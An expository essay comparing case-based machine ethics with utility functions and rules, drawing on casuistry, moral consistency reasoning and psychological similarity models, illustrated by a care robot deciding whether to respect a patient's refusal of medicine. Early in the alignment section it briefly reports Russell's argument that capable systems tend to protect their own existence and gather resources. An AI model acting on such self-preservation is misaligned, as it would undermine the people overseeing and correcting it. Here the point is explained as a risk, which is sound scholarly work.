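# Judging by resemblance to settled cases: case-based machine ethics as an alternative to utility functions

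## Utility functions, rules and settled cases as three ways to specify what is right

Case-based machine ethics is a way to give machines moral standards by example. The designers supply situations in which people already agree on the right thing to do, and a method for finding which of these a new situation most resembles. The machine then handles the new situation as it would handle the closest match. Two more familiar approaches are to write a list of rules or to write a utility function, which scores the available options so that the machine can take the best one.

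Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that act ethically on their own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 such machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They give the usual reason for building them, which is that machines are taking over some of the work of drivers, doctors, credit assessors and soldiers, and the more freedom a machine has, the more it needs moral standards. Some researchers would rather forbid a machine to act wherever people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that holding back is also a decision with moral weight. For example, a robot that does nothing when a patient refuses a pill has in effect accepted the refusal.

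### The value alignment problem

AI researchers usually discuss this as the value alignment problem, or how to build systems whose values match human values. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the problem its current form. He observed that most AI research treats a good decision as one with high expected utility, where the utility function presumably comes from a human designer. That function may not match human values, which are hard to define. A capable system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

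The damage from a bad match can be large. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing over *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose that a care robot's objective depends only on how many doses a patient swallows. The patient's distress and trust in the staff do not enter the objective, so a plan that doubles the distress to gain one more dose counts as an improvement.

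The philosopher Martin Peterson took up Russell's problem in 2018 and questioned its starting point. He proposed representing moral principles as regions in a space of cases, which a programmer could do without first writing down a utility function. He left open whether a utility function is present anyway.

### Utility functions and rules

A utility function gives every outcome or option a number, so that the best option is the one with the highest number. Where an option *a* may lead to several outcomes *o*, the machine weights each outcome by its probability and adds up:

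EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A machine that uses a utility function chooses the option with the highest expected utility (EU). Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe several working versions. One early program, Jeremy, asked its user to estimate how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person affected, and how likely that was. It returned the action with the greatest net pleasure. A later home-service robot scored each action from −5 to 5 against each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, preserve yourself), and summed the scores. Its designers tested it on requests for food, where it had to weigh obeying the person against protecting that person's health.

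Systems of this kind are comparatively easy to build, and Zhong and colleagues think the consequence-based approach may be the most popular in the field. The difficulty is in assigning the utilities. Several of the systems in their survey simply assume that utilities exist, without explaining how anyone would arrive at them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, identifies another problem when a system must pursue several independent objectives, none of which reduces to another. Preventing harm to a patient and respecting that patient's wishes seem to be two such objectives.

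A rule-based specification lists conditions and the action that each one requires, permits or forbids. The survey by Zhong and colleagues includes a car's decision tree, which starts by checking whether anything is less than 40 metres ahead and can end in emergency braking. Rules are easy to inspect, and an observer can trace a verdict back to the rule that produced it. But someone has to encode every relevant fact by hand, so this approach works best in narrow, well-understood settings.

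Rules can also conflict, so one group of researchers ranked its rules for an unmanned aircraft, which covered damage to the aircraft and collisions with hardware, people and manned aircraft. An eldercare system instead used the duties of biomedical ethics, including respect for the patient's autonomy and promotion of the patient's welfare. These are *prima facie* duties, meaning that each carries some weight but can be overridden by another. When a patient refuses medicine, autonomy and welfare may conflict, and the care robot can't decide between them unless somebody has also specified how to rank or weigh them.

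### Settled cases

In case-based ethics, a *case* is a described situation in which someone must choose between actions. A *verdict* is the judgment attached to it, such as "respect the refusal". A *settled case*, or paradigm case, is one whose right verdict people treat as known, so that other cases can be compared with it. Peterson's 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*, as quoted in Lokhorst's 2018 review *Martin Peterson*, requires that a paradigm case leave "no or negligible doubt about what ought to be done and why". The reason matters because two people who agree that a nurse should come, but disagree about why, will extend the verdict to different new cases.

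The moral justification for the method is the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Plato's *Laws* and to Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle's discussion in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* is narrower than the modern maxim, since it concerns the distribution of at least two goods between at least two people. Aristotle held that goods should be distributed according to merit, and that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The maxim therefore rules out both treating like cases differently and treating different cases as if they were alike. It does not specify what counts as merit, or more generally which similarities matter.

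Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, start from Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike and then state two premises. The first is that if two cases are fully similar in every morally relevant respect, a principle that applies to one applies to the other. The second is that if a case is more similar to the prototype of one principle (its most typical case) than to the prototype of any other, that principle should govern the case. Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, but it decides very little because two real situations are almost never fully similar. The method therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Aristotle's maxim does not imply. A new case can be nearest to a settled one and still differ from it in the single respect that ought to change the verdict. *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette's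 review of Peterson's book, accurately reports Peterson's claim that the method takes its normative force from Aristotle's maxim, but the maxim supports only the first premise.

Any case-based method goes through four steps:

1. Describe the new case in the terms used for the settled ones.
2. Retrieve the settled cases that might bear on it.
3. Compare the new case with each of them.
4. Carry over the verdict of the case or cases that it resembles most.

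A case has to be described before it can be compared with others, and any fact the description omits cannot count as a similarity or a difference. Shrader-Frechette complains that Peterson's 100- to 200-word case descriptions left out most of the morally relevant facts. The description of the greenhouse gas case raised only the issue of sustainability, so it was no surprise that most respondents chose sustainability as the principle to apply.

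In computing, this procedure is called case-based reasoning. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) defines it as deciding new cases by analogy to previous cases with known outcomes, and tries it on credit card applications. Aamodt and Plaza's classic account, *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), divides it into retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining. Reusing corresponds to carrying the verdict over. In revising and retaining, someone checks the proposed solution, corrects it if necessary, and stores the result as a new case. Many practical solutions can be checked by trying them out, but a moral verdict cannot, so a competent person has to judge it. If a program stored its own verdicts as settled cases without this check, it would base later verdicts on cases that no competent person had judged.

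Zhong and colleagues call case-based reasoning noticeably outdated in machine ethics. They blame the rise of machine learning, which also works from examples and seems to them to scale better. They base this on two early programs that compared or retrieved cases for a human reader but never reached an ethical conclusion themselves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay on what AI training and legal theory can learn from each other, instead treats case-based reasoning as a current proposal for language models and compares it with two established methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. In Constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, an AI model rates the answers according to a written list of principles.

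These methods correspond roughly to utility functions and rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that learning from human feedback assumes a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Constitutional AI begins with principles but turns them into a preference score and trains the model on that score, so it belongs to both categories. Caputo favours settled cases partly because people can often agree on what to do in a particular situation when they cannot agree on a principle. Caputo's other reason is that principles are vague. A model given the word "fairness" fills in its meaning from its training data, in ways that are hard to predict. Caputo describes an experiment in which a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity", worked surprisingly well, though more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours.

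### One refusal under three specifications

An invented example shows how the three specifications can lead to different decisions. A care robot brings a patient medicine and the patient refuses it. The robot must either respect the refusal or escalate by calling a nurse. Two scores from 0 to 1 describe each case, one for the harm that refusing would do and one for the patient's competence, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the decision.

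In settled case A, a clear-headed patient refuses a mild sleeping pill. The scores are (0.1, 0.9) and the verdict is to respect the refusal. In settled case B, a badly confused patient refuses a vital heart drug. The scores are (0.9, 0.2) and the verdict is to escalate. In the new case, N, a patient with slight memory trouble refuses an antibiotic for a fairly serious infection. The scores are (0.6, 0.7).

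The rule is "escalate if harm exceeds 0.5". Under the utility function, escalating is worth harm minus competence and respecting the refusal is worth 0, so the robot escalates when harm exceeds competence. The case-based method measures the straight-line distance from N to each settled case and copies the verdict of the nearer one. From N to A the distance is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. From N to B it is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58.

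| Specification | Case A | Case B | Case N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: harm above 0.5 | 0.1, respect | 0.9, escalate | 0.6, escalate |
| Utility: harm minus competence above 0 | −0.8, respect | 0.7, escalate | −0.1, respect |
| Nearest settled case | A itself, respect | B itself, escalate | A is nearer, respect |

On N, the utility function and the nearest settled case agree against the rule, but only because of where N happens to lie. Take a fully lucid patient who refuses a life-saving drug, with scores of (0.9, 0.95). Harm minus competence is −0.05, so the utility function still favours respecting the refusal. But this patient is closer to B (0.75 away) than to A (0.80 away), so the case-based method leads to calling the nurse, as does the rule. Many people would agree with the utility function's result, while others would want a nurse to hear such a refusal before anyone acted on it.

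All three specifications give the right verdict on A and B, so a designer cannot choose between them from the settled cases alone. Those cases also leave the details of each specification open. A harm threshold of 0.65 fits A and B as well as 0.5 does, but it reverses the rule's verdict on N. If the designer multiplies competence by a weight before subtracting it from harm, every weight between 0.12 and 4.4 fits both settled cases, but the verdict on N changes at about 0.86. In the case-based method, the designer has similar freedom to set how much a step along each scale adds to the distance. More settled cases would narrow these choices. If nurses and ethicists all agreed that the robot should respect the refusal in N, the designer would have to abandon the threshold of 0.5. But N is a hard case because people do not agree on it, so the designer needs other grounds for choosing between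 the specifications.

The three ways of specifying what is right can be compared by their robustness, manipulability and coverage. Robustness is the degree to which a verdict stays the same despite small errors in the scores and small changes to the specification. Manipulability is how easily someone can get the verdict they want by changing the description or the stock of settled cases while the morally relevant facts stay the same. Coverage is the range of situations for which a specification yields a verdict that its designers have reason to trust, including situations they did not foresee.

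## How casuistry argues from settled cases to new ones

In the late Middle Ages and the Renaissance, theologians reasoned from settled cases to work out how much penance a sin called for and to write opinions on hard questions of conscience. This practice is called casuistry. Tallmon (2001) notes in *Casuistry* that the casuists never explained their method. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin inferred it from the casuists' writings in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the book that brought casuistry back into medical ethics. They define casuistry as reasoning from paradigms and analogies to expert opinions, stated as rules, about what someone is obliged to do. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, quotes them as calling these rules "general but not universal or invariable", since they hold with certainty only in typical circumstances.

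### From the paradigm to the new case

Jonsen set out the steps in later papers, though their order varies. In the fullest version, the casuist first decides what kind of problem the case presents and then describes its circumstances. For hospital cases, Jonsen and two colleagues, a physician and a lawyer, drew up four headings: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and context such as the allocation of resources. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* presents these to clinicians as four boxes to fill in. A checklist like this helps prevent the kind of omissions that Shrader-Frechette found in Peterson's short case descriptions.

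The description should identify the maxims at stake. A maxim is a principle narrowed to fit the case. For example, the principle of autonomy might become "persons have a right to take their own risks". Hard cases usually contain several maxims that conflict. The casuist then looks for a paradigm, a settled case in which one maxim plainly applies.

Casuists order other cases by how far their circumstances depart from the paradigm. Jonsen calls this ordering taxonomy, from the Greek word for drawing up soldiers in a battle line. Tallmon illustrates it with decisions about life support. The paradigm is the patient whose brain has died, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more as cases get further from it.

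Arras, in *Principles and Particularity*, gives an example that shows the whole procedure. The medical director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The study involves filming them at meals, and they cannot give informed consent. It therefore belongs with other research on people who have not consented, and the paradigm for that type is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments. The casuist compares the circumstances one by one:

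| Circumstance | Nazi experiments | Nursing home study |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Enslaved ethnic groups | Patients with Alzheimer's disease |
| What | Lethal exposure to cold | Studying and filming how patients eat |
| Where | Death camps | A regulated home with a research review board |
| When | Between capture and execution | After patients lose capacity, with family consent and committee oversight |

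Arras concludes that the study may be far enough from the paradigm to be acceptable without the patients' consent.

An intermediate case helps show which differences matter. Beginning in the 1950s, researchers at the Willowbrook State School in New York deliberately infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. Parents had signed consent forms, some under pressure to get a child admitted, and the studies are now a standard example of unethical research. So a family's signature can't by itself make the nursing home study acceptable. Whether that study is acceptable depends largely on how little harm filming a meal does.

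The last step is to judge how firmly the paradigm's verdict still holds. Jonsen compares the paradigm to a billiard ball that sets the next one moving. The comparison provides no way to calculate how much force remains after several collisions, and Jonsen leaves that to practical wisdom. A single paradigm also may not be enough to justify a new case. The nursing home study's differences from the Nazi experiments weaken the argument against it, but they don't show that it is right. To show that, the casuist needs a second paradigm of permissible research, perhaps a review of anonymized medical records. The care robot in the earlier example had one settled case for each verdict.

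### Where settled cases get their authority

One reason to treat a case as settled is shared intuition about it. Arras observes that people are far more certain that the Nazi experiments were wrong than they are of any theory about why. If a moral theory implied that the experiments were acceptable, most people would reject the theory.

Jonsen relies more on public and professional consensus. His modern paradigms include the cases of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose father won a court case in 1976 that allowed the removal of her ventilator, and "Debbie", a dying patient whose doctor wrote in a medical journal about giving her a fatal dose of morphine. Years of argument about such cases have produced some agreement on what the doctors should have done.

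Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence that people can agree on cases comes from their own work with a US commission on research ethics in the 1970s. The eleven commissioners mostly agreed about particular cases but disagreed when they turned to principles. Braunack-Mayer replies that the commissioners were a select group dealing with unusual problems, and that only Jonsen and Toulmin's account of the discussions supports the claim. The commission also published three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, recalls that Congress had asked for them. So the commissioners could agree on principles too, at least very abstract ones.

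Braunack-Mayer looked for casuistry in ordinary practice by interviewing 15 general practitioners in South Australia in 1993. The 13 usable interviews contained 84 anecdotes. In 49, the doctor used the story to illustrate a rule of thumb, and in 25 the point of the story was its outcome. One rural doctor, explaining confidentiality, said that when friends asked about a new baby, the doctor would tell them it had arrived and that they should ring the mother for anything more. The doctors did compare cases, but often without a clear paradigm. Most of their stories were private, and no public debate had tested the verdicts. The sample is a small group of volunteers, but the findings suggest that a designer who collects cases from practitioners will get many unsettled ones.

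*Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that attention to cases is unlikely to produce agreement among people who disagree about the goods at stake. Two people who rank a longer life and a comfortable death differently will probably compare the same patient to different paradigm cases.

Past decisions are a third source of authority, and the usual one in law. They make verdicts stable and predictable but also preserve mistakes. Relying on intuition lets people correct an old verdict that now seems wrong, but it also means the settled cases can change whenever intuitions do.

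### When two like cases have different verdicts

Moral consistency reasoning is the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's model of what people do when their verdicts on similar cases clash. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) retells their main example, from Nazi-occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapses at a family's door. The mother decides they must surrender him, because the Nazis will murder them all if they find him there. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of that family giving up Marius repels her. She can find no relevant difference between him and Jan, and the family decides to help Jan.

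Campbell and Kumar call the mother's two verdicts practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The verdicts are still logically consistent, since they concern different people. Paulo illustrates the model's five steps with Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but need not give up luxuries to feed a starving child far away.

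1. Intuition gives a quick response to each case. There is a duty to save the drowning child and no duty to feed the starving one.
2. Slower reasoning picks out the similarity between the cases and the clash between the responses. It may suggest a relevant difference, such as distance, which the person then checks against intuition.
3. If distance seems not to matter, the person feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it.
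4. The person can revise the less tenable response, as Singer hopes readers will do with the one about famine. The alternative is to propose another difference, for example that only one person is in a position to save the child in the pond.
5. A new difference calls for a new comparison. Singer adds bystanders who are doing nothing to help. If the duty to save the child remains, the presence of other possible helpers cannot explain the difference, and the person returns to step 1.

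The model is good at revealing that something is wrong with a pair of verdicts, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Marius's mother could have answered that the Oslo family ought to surrender her son too. She kept the verdict about Marius because she felt it more strongly, partly out of a mother's partiality. Paulo adds that she might have reasoned differently if she had not seen Jan as a fellow Norwegian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, people's reactions to imagined cases can also depend on the order in which they meet them, even among professional philosophers.

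### Casuistry as common law morality

Paulo thinks the model is largely correct but too narrow. Most moral problems come one at a time, so someone has to remember or invent a second case before the reasoning can start. The model also doesn't help with the dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Both choices seem right, and there are no two similar cases to reconcile.

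Paulo's own method, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, adds elements of common law, the legal tradition in which judges develop the law by deciding cases. Each decision has five parts: a description of the case, the question it raises, the reasoning, a ruling on the question, and the result for the people involved. Later cases draw on the ruling. In Jan's case the ruling is roughly that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in unprovoked danger if there is a considerable chance of helping without sacrificing the family. The result is that the family should not surrender him.

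When a new case has the features named in an earlier ruling, Paulo applies that ruling directly, other things being equal. Analogy is for cases that share only some of those features, or in which the features work differently. Consistency reasoning then tests whether the cases are similar enough. As rulings accumulate, people need analogy less often. A mature system would look much like a rule-based specification, except that each rule stays linked to the case it came from and can be overridden in unusual circumstances.

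One way to handle a new case is to distinguish it, which means declining to follow a settled case because the two differ in a relevant way. Paulo adopts two conditions for this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old rule with a further condition added, and it must still justify the original decision. Suppose a doctor rightly refused to tell an employer about a patient's depression, under the rule "keep what patients tell you secret". Another patient now reveals a plan to attack a neighbour. The doctor can narrow the rule to "keep what patients tell you secret if nobody is in serious danger". The narrower rule still justifies keeping the first patient's depression secret, and it allows the doctor to warn the neighbour.

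Paulo says that Raz's conditions significantly limit the options, but they still allow some very bad ones. If the first patient was 35 and the second is 50, the doctor could add "if the patient is under 40" instead. That rule also has just one extra condition and justifies the first decision. Formal models of precedent deal with this partly by fixing in advance which features count, which Raz's two conditions don't do.

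### Whether an analogy needs a principle

The age condition is absurd because a patient's age has no bearing on whether a doctor should keep a secret. But that is a general claim about confidentiality, not a fact about either case. Beauchamp thinks casuists always depend on claims like this. In his example, one person will die without another's bone marrow. No further facts can show that the second person ought to donate unless one also accepts a value premise about helping others to survive. Similarly, a "norm of moral relevance" has to connect a settled case to a new one. Arras thinks even choosing a paradigm requires such norms. Anyone who classifies the nursing home study as research without consent has already decided that consent matters.

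The objection can also be put in logical terms. Suppose that settled case *a* has features *F* and verdict *V*, and that new case *b* also has *F*. It doesn't follow that *b* should get *V*. It would follow if we added the general principle that every case with *F* should get *V*. Waller's *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies* accordingly treats such analogies in ethics and law as deductive arguments. Shecaira's *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law* (2013) accepts most of this but argues that the analysis contains a non-deductive step. That seems right, since one verdict usually fits many principles and somebody has to choose among them.

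A premise narrower than a universal principle would also complete the argument. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* mentions one: if *V* is right in *a*, then *V* is right in *b*. Spielthenner (2014) also concludes that analogical reasoning in ethics can be logically valid and can give reasons as good as those from any other practical reasoning. But any argument becomes valid once someone adds the premise that its conclusion follows, so the casuist still has to explain why anyone should believe the narrower premise. That explanation will mention features that matter.

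Some casuists reply that principles only summarize verdicts people have already reached about cases. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. Dancy argues that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library. Particularism seems to suit casuistry because it puts cases first, but it also makes analogy less reliable. If the moral effect of any feature can change from one case to the next, a shared feature is weak evidence for a shared verdict, and the casuist has to judge the new case with little help from settled ones.

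A better reply is that principles need interpretation just as cases do. Arras describes a badly burned patient who refused treatment and asked to die. The psychoanalytic writer Robert Burt suggested that the patient might have been asking whether anyone still cared. The staff cannot use the principle of autonomy to decide which reading is correct. If they needed a further principle to apply the first one, they would need another to apply that, and so on without end. At some point people have to recognize what matters without consulting a rule, as Marius's mother did when she recognized that Jan was like her son.

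This shows that a casuist can make a good analogy without having a principle ready, which answers the strictest form of the objection. But the casuist still has general commitments. Someone who approves the nursing home study because filming does little harm has to give that reason weight in similar studies, or explain how they differ. More moderate casuists accept this, and Jonsen's maxims are already general norms. Arras and Beauchamp both end up close to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they fit. When a principle conflicts with a firm verdict, casuists would usually keep the verdict and change the principle, while Beauchamp thinks a well-founded principle can sometimes overturn a verdict.

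The casuist's reply is less useful to someone building a machine. A person may recognize what matters without being able to say how, but a program that compares cases has to count some features and ignore others. The care robot's scales for harm and competence are a norm of relevance, even though nobody wrote them as a principle. Counting every shared feature would not avoid the problem because, as Paulo points out, even a thousand shared features are no reason to carry a verdict over if none of them matters morally. The drowning child and the starving child share very little except a need for help that someone could give with little sacrifice, and Singer's argument depends entirely on that similarity.

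## How resemblance between cases is measured

A casuist can call a new case close to a paradigm without measuring how close it is, but a program has to compute the closeness. Psychologists have proposed several measures to predict which things people find alike, usually colours, animals or countries, and only rarely moral cases. The measures differ mainly in how they represent a case. Some treat it as a point in a space, others as a set of features or as a structure of relations between people.

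### Weighted distance

The care robot used straight-line distance, which is the simplest measure. With weights added, the distance between cases *x* and *y* is

d(*x*, *y*) = √( Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² )

where *x*ᵢ is the score of case *x* on scale *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that scale. With both weights at 1, the new case N (a patient with slight memory trouble refuses an antibiotic) is 0.54 from A, where the robot respects the refusal, and 0.58 from B, where it escalates. Suppose that the designer doubles the weight on the squared harm difference. N is now 0.73 from A and 0.66 from B, so the robot calls the nurse. The verdict changes once the weight on harm passes about 1.31.

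N differs from A mostly in harm and from B mostly in competence, so choosing the weights means deciding which difference matters more morally. If competence gets no weight, the robot compares only harm scores. The settled cases score 0.1 and 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the method becomes the rule "escalate if harm exceeds 0.5".

*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) uses weights to represent salience, or how much attention people give to a group of scales. A dog's shape, for example, is more salient than its smell. Salience also depends on context. "Roe" and "caviar" both refer to fish eggs, but "roe" draws attention to biology and "caviar" to food. Salience is a reasonable basis for predicting how people will sort things, but it is less suitable for setting moral weights, since people may pay little attention to something that ought to count.

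Any distance measure also makes assumptions about similarity itself. The psychologist Amos Tversky set out three of them, as Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, and questioned each one:

- *Minimality.* Everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer than that.
- *Symmetry.* The distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*.
- *The triangle inequality.* The distance from *a* to *c* is never more than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*.

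The triangle inequality would be useful to casuists, who often argue through intermediate cases, because it means that if two cases are both close to a third, they cannot be very far from each other. Tversky's counterexample is that Jamaica is like Cuba (they are neighbours) and Cuba is like Russia (their politics were similar), but Jamaica is not at all like Russia. The same thing can happen with moral cases. Research on coma patients resembles the nursing home study because the patients cannot consent. The nursing home study resembles a restaurant's security camera because both film people eating, but nobody should judge research on coma patients by comparing it with a security camera.

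### Prototypes and exemplars

When several settled cases share a verdict, the designer has to decide what to measure a new case's distance to. One option is a prototype. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of members of everyday categories. The members that people rated most typical tended to share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. Gärdenfors suggests a simpler way to find a prototype, by taking the mean of the known examples. A new item then belongs with the nearest prototype, and the points nearest to each prototype form its Voronoi cell. This idea of a prototype differs slightly from Rosch and Mervis's because the mean doesn't depend on the other categories.

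The other option is to keep every example. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes a theory that the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, in which people store individual exemplars and classify a new item by its similarity to them. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* · d(*x*, *y*))

The constant *c* sets how steeply it falls. The probability that a person assigns *x* to a category is the summed similarity of *x* to the category's exemplars, divided by its summed similarity to all the exemplars:

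P(*V* | *x*) = Σ s(*x*, *y*) over cases *y* with verdict *V* ÷ Σ s(*x*, *y*) over all cases *y*

In the care robot example, with *c* at 4 and equal weights, the similarity of N to A is exp(−2.15), or 0.116, and its similarity to B is exp(−2.33), or 0.097. "Respect" therefore gets 0.116 ÷ 0.213, or about 54%. With the doubled weight on harm, it gets about 42%. These figures predict how often people would put N with A if they sorted cases this way, not how likely it is that respecting the refusal is right. Raising *c* to 20 moves the first figure from 54% to 71% without any new information about the patient.

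Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* combines the exponential rule with city-block distance, which adds the differences on each scale without squaring them. The overall similarity is then the product of the similarities on the separate scales. N matches A fairly well on competence (0.45) but poorly on harm (0.14), so their overall similarity is only 0.06. Two cases count as very similar only if they are close on every scale, which gives some protection against relying on a settled case that matches in most respects but differs greatly in an important one.

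Averaging cases can give a different verdict from keeping them separate. Suppose an ethics committee decides that the robot should respect the lucid patient's refusal of a life-saving drug (0.9, 0.95), which becomes a third settled case, C. Another patient, with moderate memory trouble, then refuses the same drug (0.9, 0.6). This patient is 0.35 from C and 0.40 from B, so under the nearest-exemplar rule the robot respects the refusal. Nosofsky's rule also favors respecting it, at 58%. But if A and C are averaged, their mean is (0.5, 0.925), which is 0.52 from the new patient. B is then nearer, so the robot calls the nurse.

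The prototype's answer has a weak justification here, though many people would prefer it. It relies on the point (0.5, 0.925), an average of two judged cases. That point describes a lucid patient who refuses a moderately important drug, and the committee never considered such a patient. The exemplar method keeps the link to actual judgments, but a single badly judged case can determine the verdict on everything near it. The rule also adds up similarities, so its verdicts depend on how many cases of each kind are stored. Storing a second case identical to B lowers the figure for "respect" on N from 54% to 37%, even though the duplicate contains no new moral information.

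The psychological evidence does not clearly favour prototypes either. Nosofsky and Johansen show that an exemplar model can reproduce many results that others had explained by prototypes or rules, provided that people's attention to each scale can change. So people may sort things as if they had an average in mind without having computed one.

### Shared and unshared features

Tversky doubted that a few numerical scales could represent things like faces, countries or personalities. In Tversky's contrast model, each item is a set of features. If *a* has the features *A* and *b* has the features *B*, then the similarity of *a* to *b* is

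S(*a*, *b*) = θ f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α f(*A* − *B*) − β f(*B* − *A*)

The first term counts the shared features, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function f measures how salient the features are, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. In "*a* is like *b*", *a* is the subject and *b* is the referent. People tend to focus on the subject, so Tversky expected its distinctive features to count for more, making α larger than β. An obscure item should therefore seem more like a prominent one than the prominent one seems like the obscure one.

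Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. Of the 69 who chose between two wordings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students made the more prominent country the referent. To check whether this was just a habit of speech, Tversky had two further groups of 77 rate how similar the countries were, reversing the order of each pair between the groups. The ratings were higher on average when the prominent country was the referent. The effect also appeared in a task without sentences, in which 32 people briefly saw two letters and said whether they were the same. They mistook a simpler letter for a standard that contained it (such as F for E) 17.1% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4% of the time.

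Asymmetry can change a moral verdict. Suppose that a designer describes the care robot's cases by features, leaving out the refusal that they all share:

- A: the patient can explain the refusal; the drug is optional.
- B: the illness is serious; the patient has memory trouble, doesn't know where they are, and will die without the drug; no relative can be reached.
- N: the patient can explain the refusal; the illness is serious; the patient has memory trouble.

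Let every feature count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Comparison | Shared | Subject only | Referent only | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to A | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| N to B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A to N | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| B to N | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.6 |

If the designer compares the new case to the settled ones, N is more like B than like A, so the robot should escalate. Reversing the comparison makes A the closer match, so the robot should respect the refusal. Casuists usually compare the new case to the paradigm. With these weights, that favours famous, richly described paradigms, because it discounts most of their distinctive features. It is hard to see a moral reason for this. If like cases should be treated alike, it should not matter which came first. Tversky offers the model as a description of how people judge, not as a standard for judging well, so a designer can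 set α equal to β.

People also weight shared features differently when they look for similarities than when they look for differences. In one of Tversky's comparisons, 67% of one group said that West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group said that the two Germanys were more different. The students knew a great deal about the Germanys, so they could find many similarities and many differences. A well-documented moral case may likewise look like a good precedent to someone who wants to follow it and a poor one to someone who wants to distinguish it.

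The model still needs a list of features, which can come from asking people. Tversky had 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles, then used the lists to predict how similar another group would rate the vehicles. Counts of shared and unshared features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and taking account of how many people had mentioned each feature raised it to 0.87. Dry and Storms (2009), in *Similar but not the same*, found that similarities computed from features fitted into a spatial model noticeably better than direct ratings of pairs, which researchers had generally treated as the gold standard. A designer building a space of moral cases might therefore do better to ask people to list the features of each case than to ask how similar two cases are.

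### Relations and roles

A list of features can record that a case involves a nurse, a patient and a deception without recording who deceived whom. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory compares cases by their relations. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner explain in *Respects for Similarity* (1993) that an attribute belongs to one thing ("*x* is red"), while a relation connects two or more ("*x* is larger than *y*"). In Gentner's theory, an atom is like the solar system because in both, small things revolve around a more massive one. The sun's heat and yellow colour are attributes, so they don't affect the comparison.

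Suppose that a nurse conceals a drug's side effects from a patient so that the patient will accept it. In another case, a daughter conceals the terms of a loan from her father so that he will accept it. The relations are:

CAUSE( CONCEAL(nurse, patient), ACCEPT(patient, drug) )

CAUSE( CONCEAL(daughter, father), ACCEPT(father, loan) )

A computer program based on the theory, the structure-mapping engine, would compare them in four steps:

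1. It finds every possible local match, such as one CONCEAL with the other.
2. It combines these into consistent overall matches. Each item can have only one partner, and matching relations must have matching participants. If the two CONCEAL relations match, the nurse must correspond to the daughter and the patient to the father.
3. It scores each overall match, giving more credit to relations that belong to a larger connected system. CAUSE helps here because it links the other two.
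4. It proposes inferences. If the first case also contains WRONGS(nurse, patient), the program suggests WRONGS(daughter, father).

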